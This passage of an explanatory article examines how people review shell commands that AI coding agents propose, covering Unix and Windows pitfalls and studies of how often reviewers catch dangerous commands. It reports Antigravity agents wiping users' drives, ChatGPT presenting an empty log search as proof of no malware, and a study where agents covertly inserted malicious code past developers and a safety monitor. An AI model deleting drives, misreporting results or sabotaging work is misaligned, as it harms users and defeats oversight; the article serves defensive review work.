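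The user's shell replaces variables and `~` and sets up redirection before `sudo` starts, so `sudo rm -rf ~/cache` deletes a folder in the user's home, not the administrator's. `sudo echo "test" > /etc/hosts` usually fails because the user's shell tries to open the protected file without administrator rights. Agents often use `echo "test" | sudo tee /etc/hosts` instead. Here `tee` has those rights, and the command replaces the machine's entire list of fixed network names with the word "test".

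A variable can also be empty because the command runs in a second shell under `sudo`. On many systems, `sudo` discards most of the user's exported variables, so `sudo bash -c 'rm -rf "$OUT"/*'` can run as `rm -rf /*` with administrator rights even if the user has set and exported `OUT`.

### Adding up permissions

As in the earlier `chmod 666` example, each digit is a sum of 4 for reading, 2 for changing and 1 for running. The table shows the sums for the two numbers people most often confuse.

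| Who | 755 | 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Group | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Everyone else | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |

Modes 755 and 777 both let everyone read and run a file, but 777 also lets everyone change it. On a folder, write permission, which has the value 2, is the right to add, rename and delete entries. Anyone who can enter a 777 folder can normally delete files in it, even files that belong to someone else.

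For a folder, the 1 is the right to reach its contents. An agent might propose `chmod -R 600 ~/site` to keep a project private. Since 6 is 4 + 2, the owner gets permission to read and change each file but can't enter any folder. The owner may still see a list of file names, but can't open or delete the files. If an ordinary account runs the command, it may fail partway, because `chmod` changes the top folder first and then can't get inside it. With `sudo`, it would change the whole project.

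`chmod -R u=rwX,go= ~/site` does what the agent intended. The capital X gives execute permission only to folders and to files that some account could already execute. The command can also make folders usable again after a recursive `chmod 600`, but it can't restore execute permission to scripts, because the `chmod 600` erased the record of which files had it.

A permission mode sometimes has four digits. GNU lists 4000 as the value for the setuid bit, so 4755 is 755 with that bit added. A program normally runs with the rights of whoever starts it, but if the setuid bit is on, it runs with the rights of the file's owner. Some system programs, including `sudo`, need this. But if the administrator account owns a program and a command sets it to 4755, every user on the machine can run that program with administrator rights. If the program can open a shell or edit any file, those users effectively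 become administrators.

`chmod` and `chown`, which change permissions and ownership, also lack the protection that `rm` has. If `SITE` is unset in `sudo chown -R alex "$SITE"/`, the target becomes `/`, and the command tries to make `alex` the owner of every file on the machine. GNU's *Treating / specially* explains that tradition and POSIX require both commands to accept the root as a target. It adds that they are arguably more dangerous there than `rm`, because they work faster and can damage more files before an alert user interrupts them.

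### Following the output

`>` sends a command's output to a file and replaces what was there, while `>>` adds the output at the end. The earlier example used `>>` to add a shortcut to `.bashrc`. With `>`, it would have erased every other setting in the file.

When a command uses `>` to write to a file, the shell empties that file before the command runs. `sort names.txt > names.txt` therefore leaves the file empty instead of sorted, because the names are gone by the time `sort` reads it. `curl "$URL" > settings.json` destroys the old settings even if the download fails. In the website example, `> build.log` replaces the previous build's log, which is harmless unless someone still needs it.

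Agents also use redirection to write scripts. In the next example, the lines between the two `EOF` markers become the contents of `clean.sh`:

```
cat > clean.sh <<EOF
rm -rf "$OUT"/*
EOF
```

Because the first `EOF` is unquoted, the shell replaces `$OUT` with its value when it writes the file. If `OUT` has no value then, the script will contain `rm -rf ""/*`, which targets everything in the root directory whenever it runs, even if `OUT` has a value by then. With `<<'EOF'`, the file would contain `$OUT` itself, and the result would depend on its value when the script runs. A reviewer who approved the text on the screen therefore still has to read the file before approving `bash clean.sh`.

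### Opening the files behind the command

An indirect command is one whose effect another file defines. The last command in the website example, `npm run build`, is of this kind. npm is a tool for managing JavaScript packages, and it looks up the word "build" in a project file named `package.json`. Suppose that the file contains these entries:

```
"scripts": {
  "prebuild": "rm -rf $OUT/*",
  "build": "node build.js"
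}
```

npm runs `build`, but it first runs any entry with the same name and "pre" in front. The visible command therefore includes a deletion that the reviewer can't see in the prompt. npm also runs its entries in a new shell. If `OUT` has a value but nobody has exported it, the deletion that the reviewer can see is safe, and the one in `package.json` starts from the root.

`python3 setup.py` works in a similar way. Python projects have traditionally used a file of that name to build and install packages, but Python will run whatever code it contains. That code could delete a folder with `shutil.rmtree("build")`, which a reviewer looking only for `rm` commands could miss. A reviewer who knows Bash but not Python can't work out what the command will do by reading the file.

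The reviewer has to read the current version of the file. An agent may have edited `package.json` a few minutes earlier, and the command `npm run build` will look the same. A standing rule that always allows `npm run build` will also keep matching after the edit, so the agent can change what the command does without new approval.

Once the file is open, the reviewer has to apply the same steps to each line. Relative paths need care because they start from the shell's current folder, not the script's location. If `scripts/clean.sh` contains `rm -rf cache`, running it from the project folder deletes the project's `cache` folder, but running it from the home folder deletes `~/cache`.

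A command name such as `rm` may not run the program a reviewer expects. Under POSIX rules, the shell checks for shortcuts and functions with that name before it searches a list of folders for a program. The malicious shortcut that redefines `sudo` exploits this order. In Bash, `type rm` shows what the name currently refers to.

Reviewers can't trace every command through all the code it runs. A script in `package.json` might run `build.js`, which may load hundreds of packages written by strangers. It is practical to stop at code that hasn't changed since a version the reviewer trusts. Git can show whether the project's own files have changed, but most projects exclude installed packages from Git, so a reviewer who relies on Git alone is trusting those packages unchecked.

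### Finding out what the text leaves open

The text of a command doesn't show the value of `OUT`, the current folder or which files match a wildcard, because these depend on the state of the machine when the command runs. The reviewer can look them up with commands that change nothing, such as `pwd` and `ls`, but the results can go out of date. *The blast radius principle* points out that someone could replace a folder with a link between the check and the deletion. A build that is still running could also add files that the wildcard will match.

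Other facts may not be on the machine, and only the people involved can supply them. For example, a colleague may be relying on a file, or the user may have meant a different folder from the one the agent chose.

Whether a backup exists is often the most important unknown. The command `rm -rf build/*` doesn't show whether the files have been copied elsewhere, and it would also delete a backup folder inside `build`. GNU warns people who want to be sure a file is gone that its contents can usually be recovered after `rm` deletes it, but recovery can require special software and may fail once the system has reused the space. Unless the reviewer can find a recent copy outside the target folder, the safe assumption is that the deletion is permanent.

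## What changes between Linux, macOS and Windows?

The eight steps for reading a command apply on every operating system, but the same command can have different effects on each. Like Linux, macOS is a Unix-like system, so most of what a reviewer knows about Linux also applies to it, which makes the exceptions easy to miss. Windows has its own shells, permission system and way of granting administrator rights. PowerShell, its main shell, accepts some Linux command names, such as `rm`, but with different options.

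The table gives a usual command for each of four effects.

| Effect | Linux | macOS | Windows (PowerShell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder and everything in it | `rm -rf old` | `rm -rf old` | `Remove-Item old -Recurse -Force` |
| Open a folder to everyone | `chmod -R 777 shared` | `chmod -R 777 shared` | `icacls shared /grant Everyone:F /T` |
| Get administrator rights | `sudo` before the command | `sudo` before the command | `Start-Process powershell -Verb RunAs` |
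| Start a background program at every boot | `sudo systemctl enable backup` | `sudo cp backup.plist /Library/LaunchDaemons/` | `Set-Service backup -StartupType Automatic` |

The last macOS command looks like an ordinary file copy, but macOS loads the jobs defined in the destination folder every time the computer starts. The last Windows command works only in a session that already has administrator rights, but its text doesn't show this.

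### Bash and zsh

Terminal, the macOS app for typing commands, has used zsh by default since 2019. Zsh and Bash run most lines the same way, but they differ when an unquoted variable contains a space. If `OUT` holds `photos 2024`, as in the earlier example, `rm -rf $OUT` deletes two items, `photos` and `2024`, in Bash but only the folder `photos 2024` in zsh. A developer can therefore try a line safely in Terminal and then lose the wrong folders when the same line runs in a Bash script. The command `bash clean.sh` runs the script in Bash even when the user types it into zsh. Putting the variable in quotation marks, as `"$OUT"`, makes both shells delete only the folder `photos 2024`.

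An AI system may label a command for a different shell from the one that will run it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* examines advice that ChatGPT gave in March 2026 on checking a Mac for malware. ChatGPT labelled every command for Bash, although the default shell was zsh. The label did no damage because the commands only read information, but none of them did what ChatGPT claimed. One was meant to search a year of logs for removed malware, and ChatGPT presented an empty result as proof that there had been none, but the logs on the Macs tested went back about a month at most.

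By default, zsh also prompts for confirmation before deleting all the files when a person types `rm *`. A shell that an agent starts to run one command normally isn't interactive, so it shows no prompt.

### Familiar programs on a Mac

Many macOS command-line programs come from BSD, a branch of Unix, while most Linux systems use GNU versions. Programs with the same name can therefore handle options differently. GNU `rm` accepts options after file names, so `rm notes.txt -i` prompts for confirmation before deleting `notes.txt`. The macOS version treats everything after the first file name as another file name, so it deletes `notes.txt` without prompting and then reports that it can't find a file named `-i`.

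The macOS version of a command is sometimes safer. The earlier example `xargs git clean -fd < folders.txt` can clean the whole current folder on Linux if the list is empty. On macOS, `xargs` does nothing when it receives no input.

Linux normally treats `Build` and `build` as different folders, but macOS and Windows normally treat them as the same one. `rm -rf Build` therefore leaves `build` alone on Linux but deletes it on a Mac.

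macOS also limits what an administrator can do. System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, stops even the root account from changing most of the operating system's own files. With `sudo`, `rm -rf /bin/*` would cripple a typical Linux system, but on a Mac with the protection switched on, it would fail. Turning the protection off requires restarting the computer in recovery mode, so an agent can't do it from an ordinary session.

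The protection doesn't cover the user's documents, photographs or projects, which are often harder to replace than the operating system. macOS asks before an app first opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, but the permission applies to the whole app. Once a user has allowed Terminal to open Documents, later commands in Terminal can open it without another prompt.

### Three shells, three meanings

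Windows comes with two shells, PowerShell and the older Command Prompt. An agent on Windows may use either, or a copy of Bash that came with Git. The next table compares symbols that appear in all three.

| Text | Bash | PowerShell | Command Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a ; b` | Runs `b` whether or not `a` succeeds | Same | Doesn't separate commands |
| `a && b` | Runs `b` only if `a` succeeds | Same in version 7, an error in version 5.1 | Same as Bash |
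| `a & b` | Runs `a` in the background and starts `b` | Same in version 7, an error in version 5.1 | Runs `a`, then `b` |
| Variable | `$OUT` | `$OUT` or `$env:OUT` | `%OUT%` |
| Backtick | Runs the command between two backticks | Cancels the special meaning of the next character | Ordinary character |

A single `&` works differently in the Windows Command Prompt and in Bash, and confusing the two can delete the wrong files. In the Command Prompt, `cd dist & del /q *` deletes the files in `dist`, provided the folder exists. If an agent uses `&` the same way in Bash and proposes `cd dist & rm -rf *`, Bash changes folder only in a background copy of itself, so the deletion runs in the original folder.

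Joining `cd` and a delete command with `&&` doesn't guarantee that the deletion happens in the intended folder. Suppose a Command Prompt session is on the C: drive and an agent proposes `cd D:\shop && del /q *`. The `cd` command succeeds, but without the `/d` option it doesn't switch drives, so `del` removes the files in the current folder on C:. In PowerShell, `cd D:\shop` does switch drives.

The danger of an empty variable carries over to PowerShell almost unchanged. If `OUT` has no value, `Remove-Item "$OUT\*" -Recurse -Force` targets `\*`. A leading backslash means the root of the current drive, so the command targets everything on that drive.

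### When `rm` is not `rm`

Microsoft's *Remove-Item* reference lists `rm` as an alias for `Remove-Item` on Windows only. In PowerShell on Linux or macOS, `rm` runs the system's own program.

In PowerShell on Windows, `rm` is an alias for `Remove-Item`, which has no `-rf` option, so `rm -rf build` produces an error. The agent will probably retry with a version that works, such as `rm build -Recurse -Force`. PowerShell also accepts shortened options and other aliases, so `ri build -r -fo` does the same thing. A reviewer who looks only for `rm -rf` will miss both commands.

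Quotation marks are riskier because they switch wildcards off in Bash but not in PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, which interprets wildcards itself. In Bash, `rm "*"` deletes a file named `*`, while in PowerShell, `Remove-Item "*"` targets everything in the current folder. Square brackets are also wildcards, so `Remove-Item "report[1].txt"` deletes `report1.txt` and leaves `report[1].txt` in place. The `-LiteralPath` option makes PowerShell take the name exactly as written.

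An exclusion can also protect less than it seems to. An agent might propose this line to clear a website but keep its pictures:

```
Remove-Item C:\site\* -Recurse -Exclude *.jpg
```

According to Microsoft, `-Exclude` combined with `-Recurse` filters only top-level items. PowerShell keeps pictures directly inside `C:\site` but deletes the `images` folder and every picture in it.

### Deletion without a recycle bin

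`rm`, `Remove-Item` and the Command Prompt's `rmdir` bypass the Recycle Bin on Windows and the Trash on macOS, which belong mainly to the graphical file managers. On many Linux desktops, `gio trash old` moves `old` to the trash, and a reviewer can ask the agent to use that command instead.

Recovery software is a poor way to undo a deletion because it often can't restore file names. In *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an agent deleted the contents of a laptop's drive. The user says a recovery program returned about 500,000 unnamed files in 300 folders, and they gave up.

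PowerShell has a standard way to preview many commands, which Bash lacks. With `-WhatIf` added, `Remove-Item` reports what it would delete without deleting anything. In Microsoft's sample output, each line names an operation and the file it would affect, such as `C:\scripts\test.vbs`.

In PowerShell, `Remove-Item C:\site -Recurse -WhatIf` previews the deletion but lists only the top folder, not the thousands of files that may be inside. Separate programs such as `git` and `icacls` don't support `-WhatIf`. Some Linux programs have their own previews, including `git clean -n`, and replacing `rm` with `ls -d` shows which names a wildcard matches.

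A recursive deletion may also stop halfway on Windows, which usually prevents a file from being deleted while a running program has it open. Linux and macOS allow this. A command that ends with an error on Windows may therefore have already deleted some files.

### Permission bits and access lists

Linux and macOS normally describe access to a file with the three digits explained earlier, one each for the owner, a group and everyone else. Windows uses an access-control list, which can have any number of entries, each allowing or denying certain rights to an account or group. Microsoft's *icacls* reference describes the program that displays and changes these lists. Its `/grant` option adds rights, `/deny` blocks them, and `/t` extends the change to subfolders.

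The Windows command `icacls shared /grant Everyone:F /T` resembles `chmod -R 777 shared` on Linux and macOS, but it grants more rights. F means full access, which includes the right to change permissions and take ownership, so any account that falls under "Everyone" could lock out the others. With mode 777, only the owner and the administrator can change a file's permissions.

Everyone on Windows also covers more people than the last digit of a Linux mode. That digit applies only to people who are neither the owner nor in the file's group, so removing their access doesn't affect the owner's. Everyone includes the owner, so an agent that tries to protect a project with `/deny Everyone:F` will shut out the user as well, although the owner can normally repair the access control list.

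The word might not even appear in the command. As uucp.hu's *iCACLS.exe (2003 sp2, Vista+)* points out, the group name works only if Windows is running in English. A command meant for any language uses the group's identification number instead:

```
icacls shared /grant *S-1-1-0:F /T
```

Like the earlier line, this gives everyone access to the folder. A reviewer is unlikely to guess what the number means, so it is worth looking up.

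Some Windows permission grants also cover files created later. To restore administrators' access to a folder, IBM suggests a command that grants the rights `(OI)(CI)(F)`. The first two codes make new files and subfolders inherit the grant. `chmod -R` changes only the files and folders that exist when it runs, so a reviewer used to Linux may underestimate how long a Windows grant lasts.

Changing a file's owner also has different effects on Linux and Windows. On Linux, `sudo chown -R alex project` usually gives Alex access at once, because the first digit of the mode applies to the new owner. On Windows, ownership and access are separate. Microsoft describes `takeown` as a way for an administrator to regain access to a file by becoming its owner, but the new owner may still have to use the right to change the file's access list before opening it. Microsoft (2015) describes an employee who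 used administrator rights to run `takeown /f . /r` on a tree of folders, confirmed that he owned the files, and still couldn't open them.

A Windows reviewer can expect to see `takeown` and `icacls` together. `takeown` changes the owner of every file in the tree and keeps no record of the previous owners. The reviewer can ask the agent to save the access lists first with `icacls shared /save before.txt /t`, so that the `/restore` option can put them back later.

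### Elevating a command or a session

On Linux and macOS, `sudo` elevates a single command, but for several minutes after the user enters a password, further `sudo` commands can commonly run without another password prompt.

Windows typically elevates a whole program. If a developer opens PowerShell as an administrator and starts an agent in it, every command the agent runs has administrator rights. `Remove-Item C:\Tools -Recurse` looks the same in an ordinary session and an elevated one. The reviewer can check which it is by running `whoami /groups` and looking for "High Mandatory Level". On Linux, opening a root shell with `sudo -i` has a similar effect, and `id -u` prints 0 in that shell. Recent versions of Windows 11 also have an optional `sudo` command.

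When an agent elevates a shell on Windows, the consent dialog gives a reviewer little information for judging the risk. It names the program that would get administrator rights, such as Windows PowerShell, and its publisher, Microsoft. Both are trustworthy, but the risk is in the script that PowerShell will run.

In *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* (2011), Motiee observed and interviewed 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7. Of these, 69% did not use and respond to the privilege elevation dialogs correctly. All 45 worked in an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the risks of doing so or the benefits of a more limited account.

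In a follow-up study, Motiee asked 48 participants to assess thirteen pieces of information that a dialog could include. They found six the most useful and understandable: the program's name, origin, description and digital certificate, the result of a virus scan, and the changes the program would make. A command reviewer most needs to know about the changes, and a dialog that names only PowerShell leaves them out.

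These results are old and don't measure how reviewers perform today. Microsoft has since redesigned the dialog, and the participants were ordinary computer users making decisions about programs, not developers reading commands. The study still shows that people can use an elevation system for years without understanding what it protects.

### The registry and configuration files

Linux programs keep most of their settings in text files, which a reviewer can open, copy and compare. Windows and many of its programs keep settings in the registry, a central database organised as a tree of folder-like "keys". The HKLM branch applies to the whole machine and HKCU to the current user.

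PowerShell treats the registry as if it were a drive, so the command that deletes a folder can also delete settings. Microsoft gives this example:

```
Remove-Item HKLM:\Software\MyCompany\OldApp -Recurse
```

In the PowerShell command `Remove-Item HKLM:\Software\OldApp -Recurse`, the prefix `HKLM:` is the only sign that the target is a Windows registry key and not a folder. If an earlier command has moved the session to `HKLM:\Software`, `Remove-Item OldApp -Recurse` deletes the same key without showing the prefix. The reviewer can run `Get-Location` to check where the session is. Deleted keys don't go to the recycle bin, but `reg export` can save a key to a file beforehand.

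A Windows registry change can also start a program every time the user logs in. An agent can do this by adding a value under `HKCU:\Software\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Run`, normally without administrator rights. Git doesn't track the registry, so the change won't appear in a diff.

Commands that set variables differ in how long they last. In Bash, `export PATH="$PATH:$HOME/tools"` adds a folder to the list that the shell searches for programs, and the change ends with the session. In the Command Prompt, `set PATH=%PATH%;C:\Tools` is just as temporary, but the similarly named `setx` stores the value in the registry, where it stays until someone changes it:

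```
setx PATH "%PATH%;C:\Tools"
```

`setx` also cuts the value off after 1,024 characters, so a user with a long list can lose the entries at the end. Programs that worked before may then fail in every new window.

### The drives that Antigravity deleted

In the best-known Windows accident of this kind, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's D: drive while clearing a project's cache in November 2025. The user, a Greek photographer and graphic designer who knew only a little web programming, was using it to write a program for sorting photographs. He couldn't recover the files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), which is based partly on an interview with him, identifies him only as Tassos M.

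The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `/s` option includes everything inside the folder, `/q` turns off the confirmation question, and `d:\` is the root of the drive. A harmless cleanup of one cache folder would have used the same options, so a reviewer could have spotted the mistake only by checking the target.

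Tassos M had switched on Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without asking, so he had no chance to review this one. The case shows how much a short Windows command can destroy, but we can't tell from it whether he would have caught the problem if he had reviewed the command. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

A second user described a similar loss in *CRITICAL BUG*, another post on Google's forum. On 21 July 2026 he told Antigravity to delete the working folders from the current session, and it ran `rmdir /s /q \` on his Windows 11 laptop. The single backslash meant the root of the C: drive. He first wrote that the command ran without confirmation, but later added that Antigravity often asked for permission and that a long run of successful steps conditions people to approve. It isn't clear whether he approved this command.

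His account of the damage is also inconsistent. He first described decades of files as unrecoverable, then said he had restored most of them from the cloud. He also reported that the command had destroyed Windows itself, but he quoted a message in which the agent mentioned only personal folders. Windows normally prevents an unelevated command from deleting its system files, so the damage would depend partly on whether the session was elevated.

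Quotation marks offer one possible explanation for a lone backslash. Suppose an agent is working in PowerShell and calls the Command Prompt to delete a cache:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\shop\cache\""
```

In Bash, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text, so the inner marks would surround the path. PowerShell uses the backtick for that purpose, so it ends the text at the second quotation mark, just after the backslash. In PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows, `rmdir` can then receive two targets, `\` (the root of the current drive) and `D:\shop\cache\`. Neither user's account has enough detail to confirm that this happened, but a reviewer who knows only Bash would see nothing wrong with the line.

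These cases don't establish that agents are more dangerous on Windows, because they all involve one product and come from users' own reports, and nobody knows how many similar commands ran correctly. However, one forum member wrote that Antigravity handled PowerShell much worse than the Linux shell he used at home.

### Linux inside Windows

Many developers run Linux inside Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, or WSL. An agent there uses Bash and Linux programs, but the Windows C: drive appears as the folder `/mnt/c`. This command therefore deletes a Windows folder, again without using the Recycle Bin:

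```
rm -rf /mnt/c/Users/alex/Documents/old
```

In Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), one mistaken deletion can damage both Linux and Windows files. If an empty variable turns a command into `rm -rf /*`, the targets include `/mnt`, which gives access to the user's Windows files. Adding `sudo` gives the command root rights over the Linux files but doesn't raise its rights on Windows, where it can still delete whatever the Windows user could.

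`chmod` doesn't reliably change permissions on Windows files. By default, running `chmod 600 /mnt/c/Users/alex/key.pem` in WSL doesn't make the key private, because WSL doesn't change the file's Windows access list. The Bash that comes with Git for Windows has the same problem. In both, the command may finish without an error, so the reviewer has to check the result with `icacls`.

An agent using Bash in WSL can also run Windows commands by starting `powershell.exe` or `cmd.exe`, and the rest of the line may then follow Windows rules. Windows programs can reach the Linux files through the network address `\\wsl.localhost`.

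A command's effect can also depend on whether it runs in a container, an isolated environment that usually has its own files. Deleting everything in a container may therefore be harmless. Liu and colleagues single out the Docker option `-v /:/host`, which removes much of that isolation. On a Linux machine, it makes the computer's entire file system available inside the container as `/host`.

Reviewers also need to check which system a remote command will run on. `ssh server "rm -rf build"` deletes a folder on the server, whichever system the developer's laptop uses, so a prompt in a Windows window may show a command that follows Linux rules. `uname` prints "Linux" or "Darwin" (the core of macOS) in a Unix shell, and `$PSVersionTable` shows the PowerShell version and operating system in PowerShell.

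### Does skill on one system carry over?

No published study appears to have given the same reviewers equivalent commands on Linux, macOS and Windows. Motiee's participants all used Windows and were not tested on `sudo` or any other system.

Research on recognising risky commands also leans towards Linux. Notaro and colleagues trained their classifier on 71,164 Bash scripts and removed commands for other shells from their test set. Nearly all the examples Liu and colleagues publish for their checker are Unix commands. On their scale from 0 to 1, `chown` scores 0.75, while a command missing from the checker's list starts at 0.35, slightly below an ordinary download.

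A person could make the same error by treating an unfamiliar command as moderately safe. Someone who would stop `chmod -R 777` on a shared server might approve `icacls shared /grant *S-1-1-0:F /T` because nothing in it looks dangerous. How often this happens is unknown.

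## How often do people catch a dangerous command?

In three tests published in 2026, people caught from about 6% to about 66% of the dangers the organisers had prepared. The lowest figure comes from a study in which an agent sabotaged code during a task of about five hours, and the highest from a one-minute browser game. People caught 13.6% in an experiment by Anthropic, which was the only one of the three to use approval prompts in the middle of a longer piece of work.

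### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they came up. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

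Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. In a sample this large, chance would normally change that percentage by only about two points either way. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The table combines the two sets of decisions. Anthropic gives the totals and the figures 800 and 6, and the other two are calculated from these by subtraction.

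| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught nearly everything the testers caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A person may add more in real work, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted, and the main argument for human review concerns commands whose danger depends on the user's intent.

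About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Someone who reads every prompt slowly may never reach the fiftieth, so the late group could contain more testers who had clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the command at random.

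The largest gap in the results is that they don't show how often testers blocked harmless prompts. If that rate was also 13.6%, the same as for the dangerous command, the testers showed no ability to tell the two apart. The nearest available comparison is the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, since nearly all of those prompts are presumably harmless. That share was 7% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, and 3% in the August announcement. By that rough standard, the testers as a whole did somewhat better than chance, but those who saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts blocked it about as often as users reject prompts in general.

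It is also unclear how well the testers understood shell commands. The announcement calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, quoted by Willison, calls them "paid developers". Someone who can't read shell commands would miss most dangers even when concentrating. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the dangers were.

The setting probably affected the result too, but the direction isn't clear. A developer in a disposable test environment has no photographs or customer records to lose and may assume the organisers have made everything safe, so approving an alarming command there is less careless than approving it on one's own laptop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

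Anthropic had a stake in these figures, because it published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low catch rate for people supported that change. The company has since gone further. Its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onwards, replacing the Manual default described earlier. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to want the commands, the instructions and the false alarms published. It doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and an outside vendor recorded the answers.

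Willison accepted that automated checking is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Each person saw only one planted command, so the result also doesn't show whether one tester in seven is careful nearly all the time or every tester notices about one danger in seven. An employer could deal with the first situation by choosing reviewers well, but not the second.

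### Sixty seconds against the clock

The browser game takes nearly the opposite approach. The player has 60 seconds to approve or deny as many commands from an AI coding agent as possible. Some commands are routine, and others suggest that the agent has gone wrong or that an attacker controls it. The player earns points for correct decisions and loses points for mistakes, which also freeze the game for a few seconds.

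In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reported that the average player of a command-approval game caught 66.3% of threats. The data covered more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players reviewed about ten commands per play, with at most six seconds for each. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical play included three or four.

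Players took very different approaches, which the average doesn't show. In 7% of cases, the player approved every prompt. In another 35.2%, the player caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all cases combined this with blocking at most one in five safe commands. In the remaining 14.4%, the player caught every threat partly by blocking many commands, and sometimes by blocking all of them.

Players also caught some kinds of threats more often than others. The next table shows the share of threats that players approved in each of the game's four categories.

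| Category | Typical effects | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole file system, opening every file to everyone | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a scheduled job, tampering with Git's settings | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution | Sending data to an unknown service, installing an imitation package | 33.4% |
| Out-of-scope access | Reading stored login keys for cloud services | 35.0% |

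Players missed commands that tried to read login keys and other files outside the project three times as often as they missed obviously destructive ones. `rm -rf /` looks alarming to anyone who has heard of it, while a command that displays a file looks routine for an agent.

Of the game's 37 threats, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, an indirect command that they approved 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a report on the size of a program, but the command's entry in `package.json` also sent data to an outside service. The game displayed this entry in the agent's history just above the prompt, so players could see it without opening the file.

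The game had two more threats of the same kind, `npm run setup` (missed 48.0% of the time) and `npm run deploy` (44.9%). Across all three, players missed the threat in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran hostile code. scalex.dev concludes that a familiar script name roughly doubles an attack's chance of success. The figures fit that conclusion, but the game never showed players the same attack both directly and behind a script name, so the three commands may have been harder to spot for other reasons.

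Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, the routine deletion from the website example, 45% of the time, more often than they blocked `npm run analyze` (35.3%). Many seem to have reacted to `rm -rf` itself without considering the target. In 43% of cases, players also blocked a command that frees a network port by stopping the program using it, and in 59%, they blocked one that tells npm to fetch packages from a company's internal server.

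Some of these errors are debatable. A player can't know whether the internal package server really belongs to the company, and in a real job would ask a colleague. The game counts `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the zsh shell's settings file, as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News objected that many people keep no secrets in that file. For players who don't, approving the command was correct. The published miss rates therefore partly reflect disagreement about what is dangerous.

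The game has other weaknesses as a measurement. Anyone could play, so nobody knows how many players were developers. The 40,000 plays may include many repeat attempts by people who had learned the answers. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a few people also submitted invented scores without playing. Those few would barely change averages based on tens of thousands of plays.

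Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of the minute. The game's first write-up attributes the rise to fatigue. The later one raises the possibility that players rushed as time ran out, which seems the likelier explanation for a change within 60 seconds.

When Anthropic's figures came out a few days later, scalex.dev welcomed them as confirmation. Both tests found that people let many dangerous commands through, but the catch rates of 66% and 14% are so different that the gap needs an explanation.

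### Five hours with an agent that sabotages the work

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) looks at the code an agent writes rather than the commands it proposes. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours working with an agent on a programming task that imitated real development work. The agent ran on one of four AI models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. While helping, it also tried to complete a hidden task by putting malicious code into the project. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

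In one version of the experiment, a safety monitor warned the developers. The monitor made sabotage succeed less often, but 56% of the participants in that version still accepted the malicious code. The difference between 94% and 56% doesn't measure how much the monitor helped, because the 94% counts people who didn't notice the sabotage, while the 56% counts everyone who accepted the code, including any who had noticed a problem.

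Unlike a person at an approval prompt, these developers had hours in which they could return to the code, run it and ask the agent about it. But they also faced a harder problem, because the agent was trying to deceive them, whereas Anthropic's planted command was plainly visible in the prompt. With little more than 100 participants, 6% is only a handful of people, so the exact catch rate is uncertain. It is much more certain that a large majority missed the sabotage.

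The result is relevant to command review mainly for indirect commands, which run the project's code. When a developer approves `npm run build` after the agent has edited the project, their chance of catching a dangerous effect depends on how well they read those edits. The study offers little guidance on commands that don't run the project's code, such as deletions or permission changes.

### What the tests asked of people

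Two smaller studies help explain why the catch rates differ so much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during an invented day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

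These participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones (the false-alarm rate). The difference shows that they could distinguish between the two kinds. The prompts described each action in plain language, so participants only had to judge whether the task called for it, without working out what a command would do.

The unrequested action people allowed most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Many travellers would welcome such a call, so some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Without that action, the group's catch rate would have been 67.6%.

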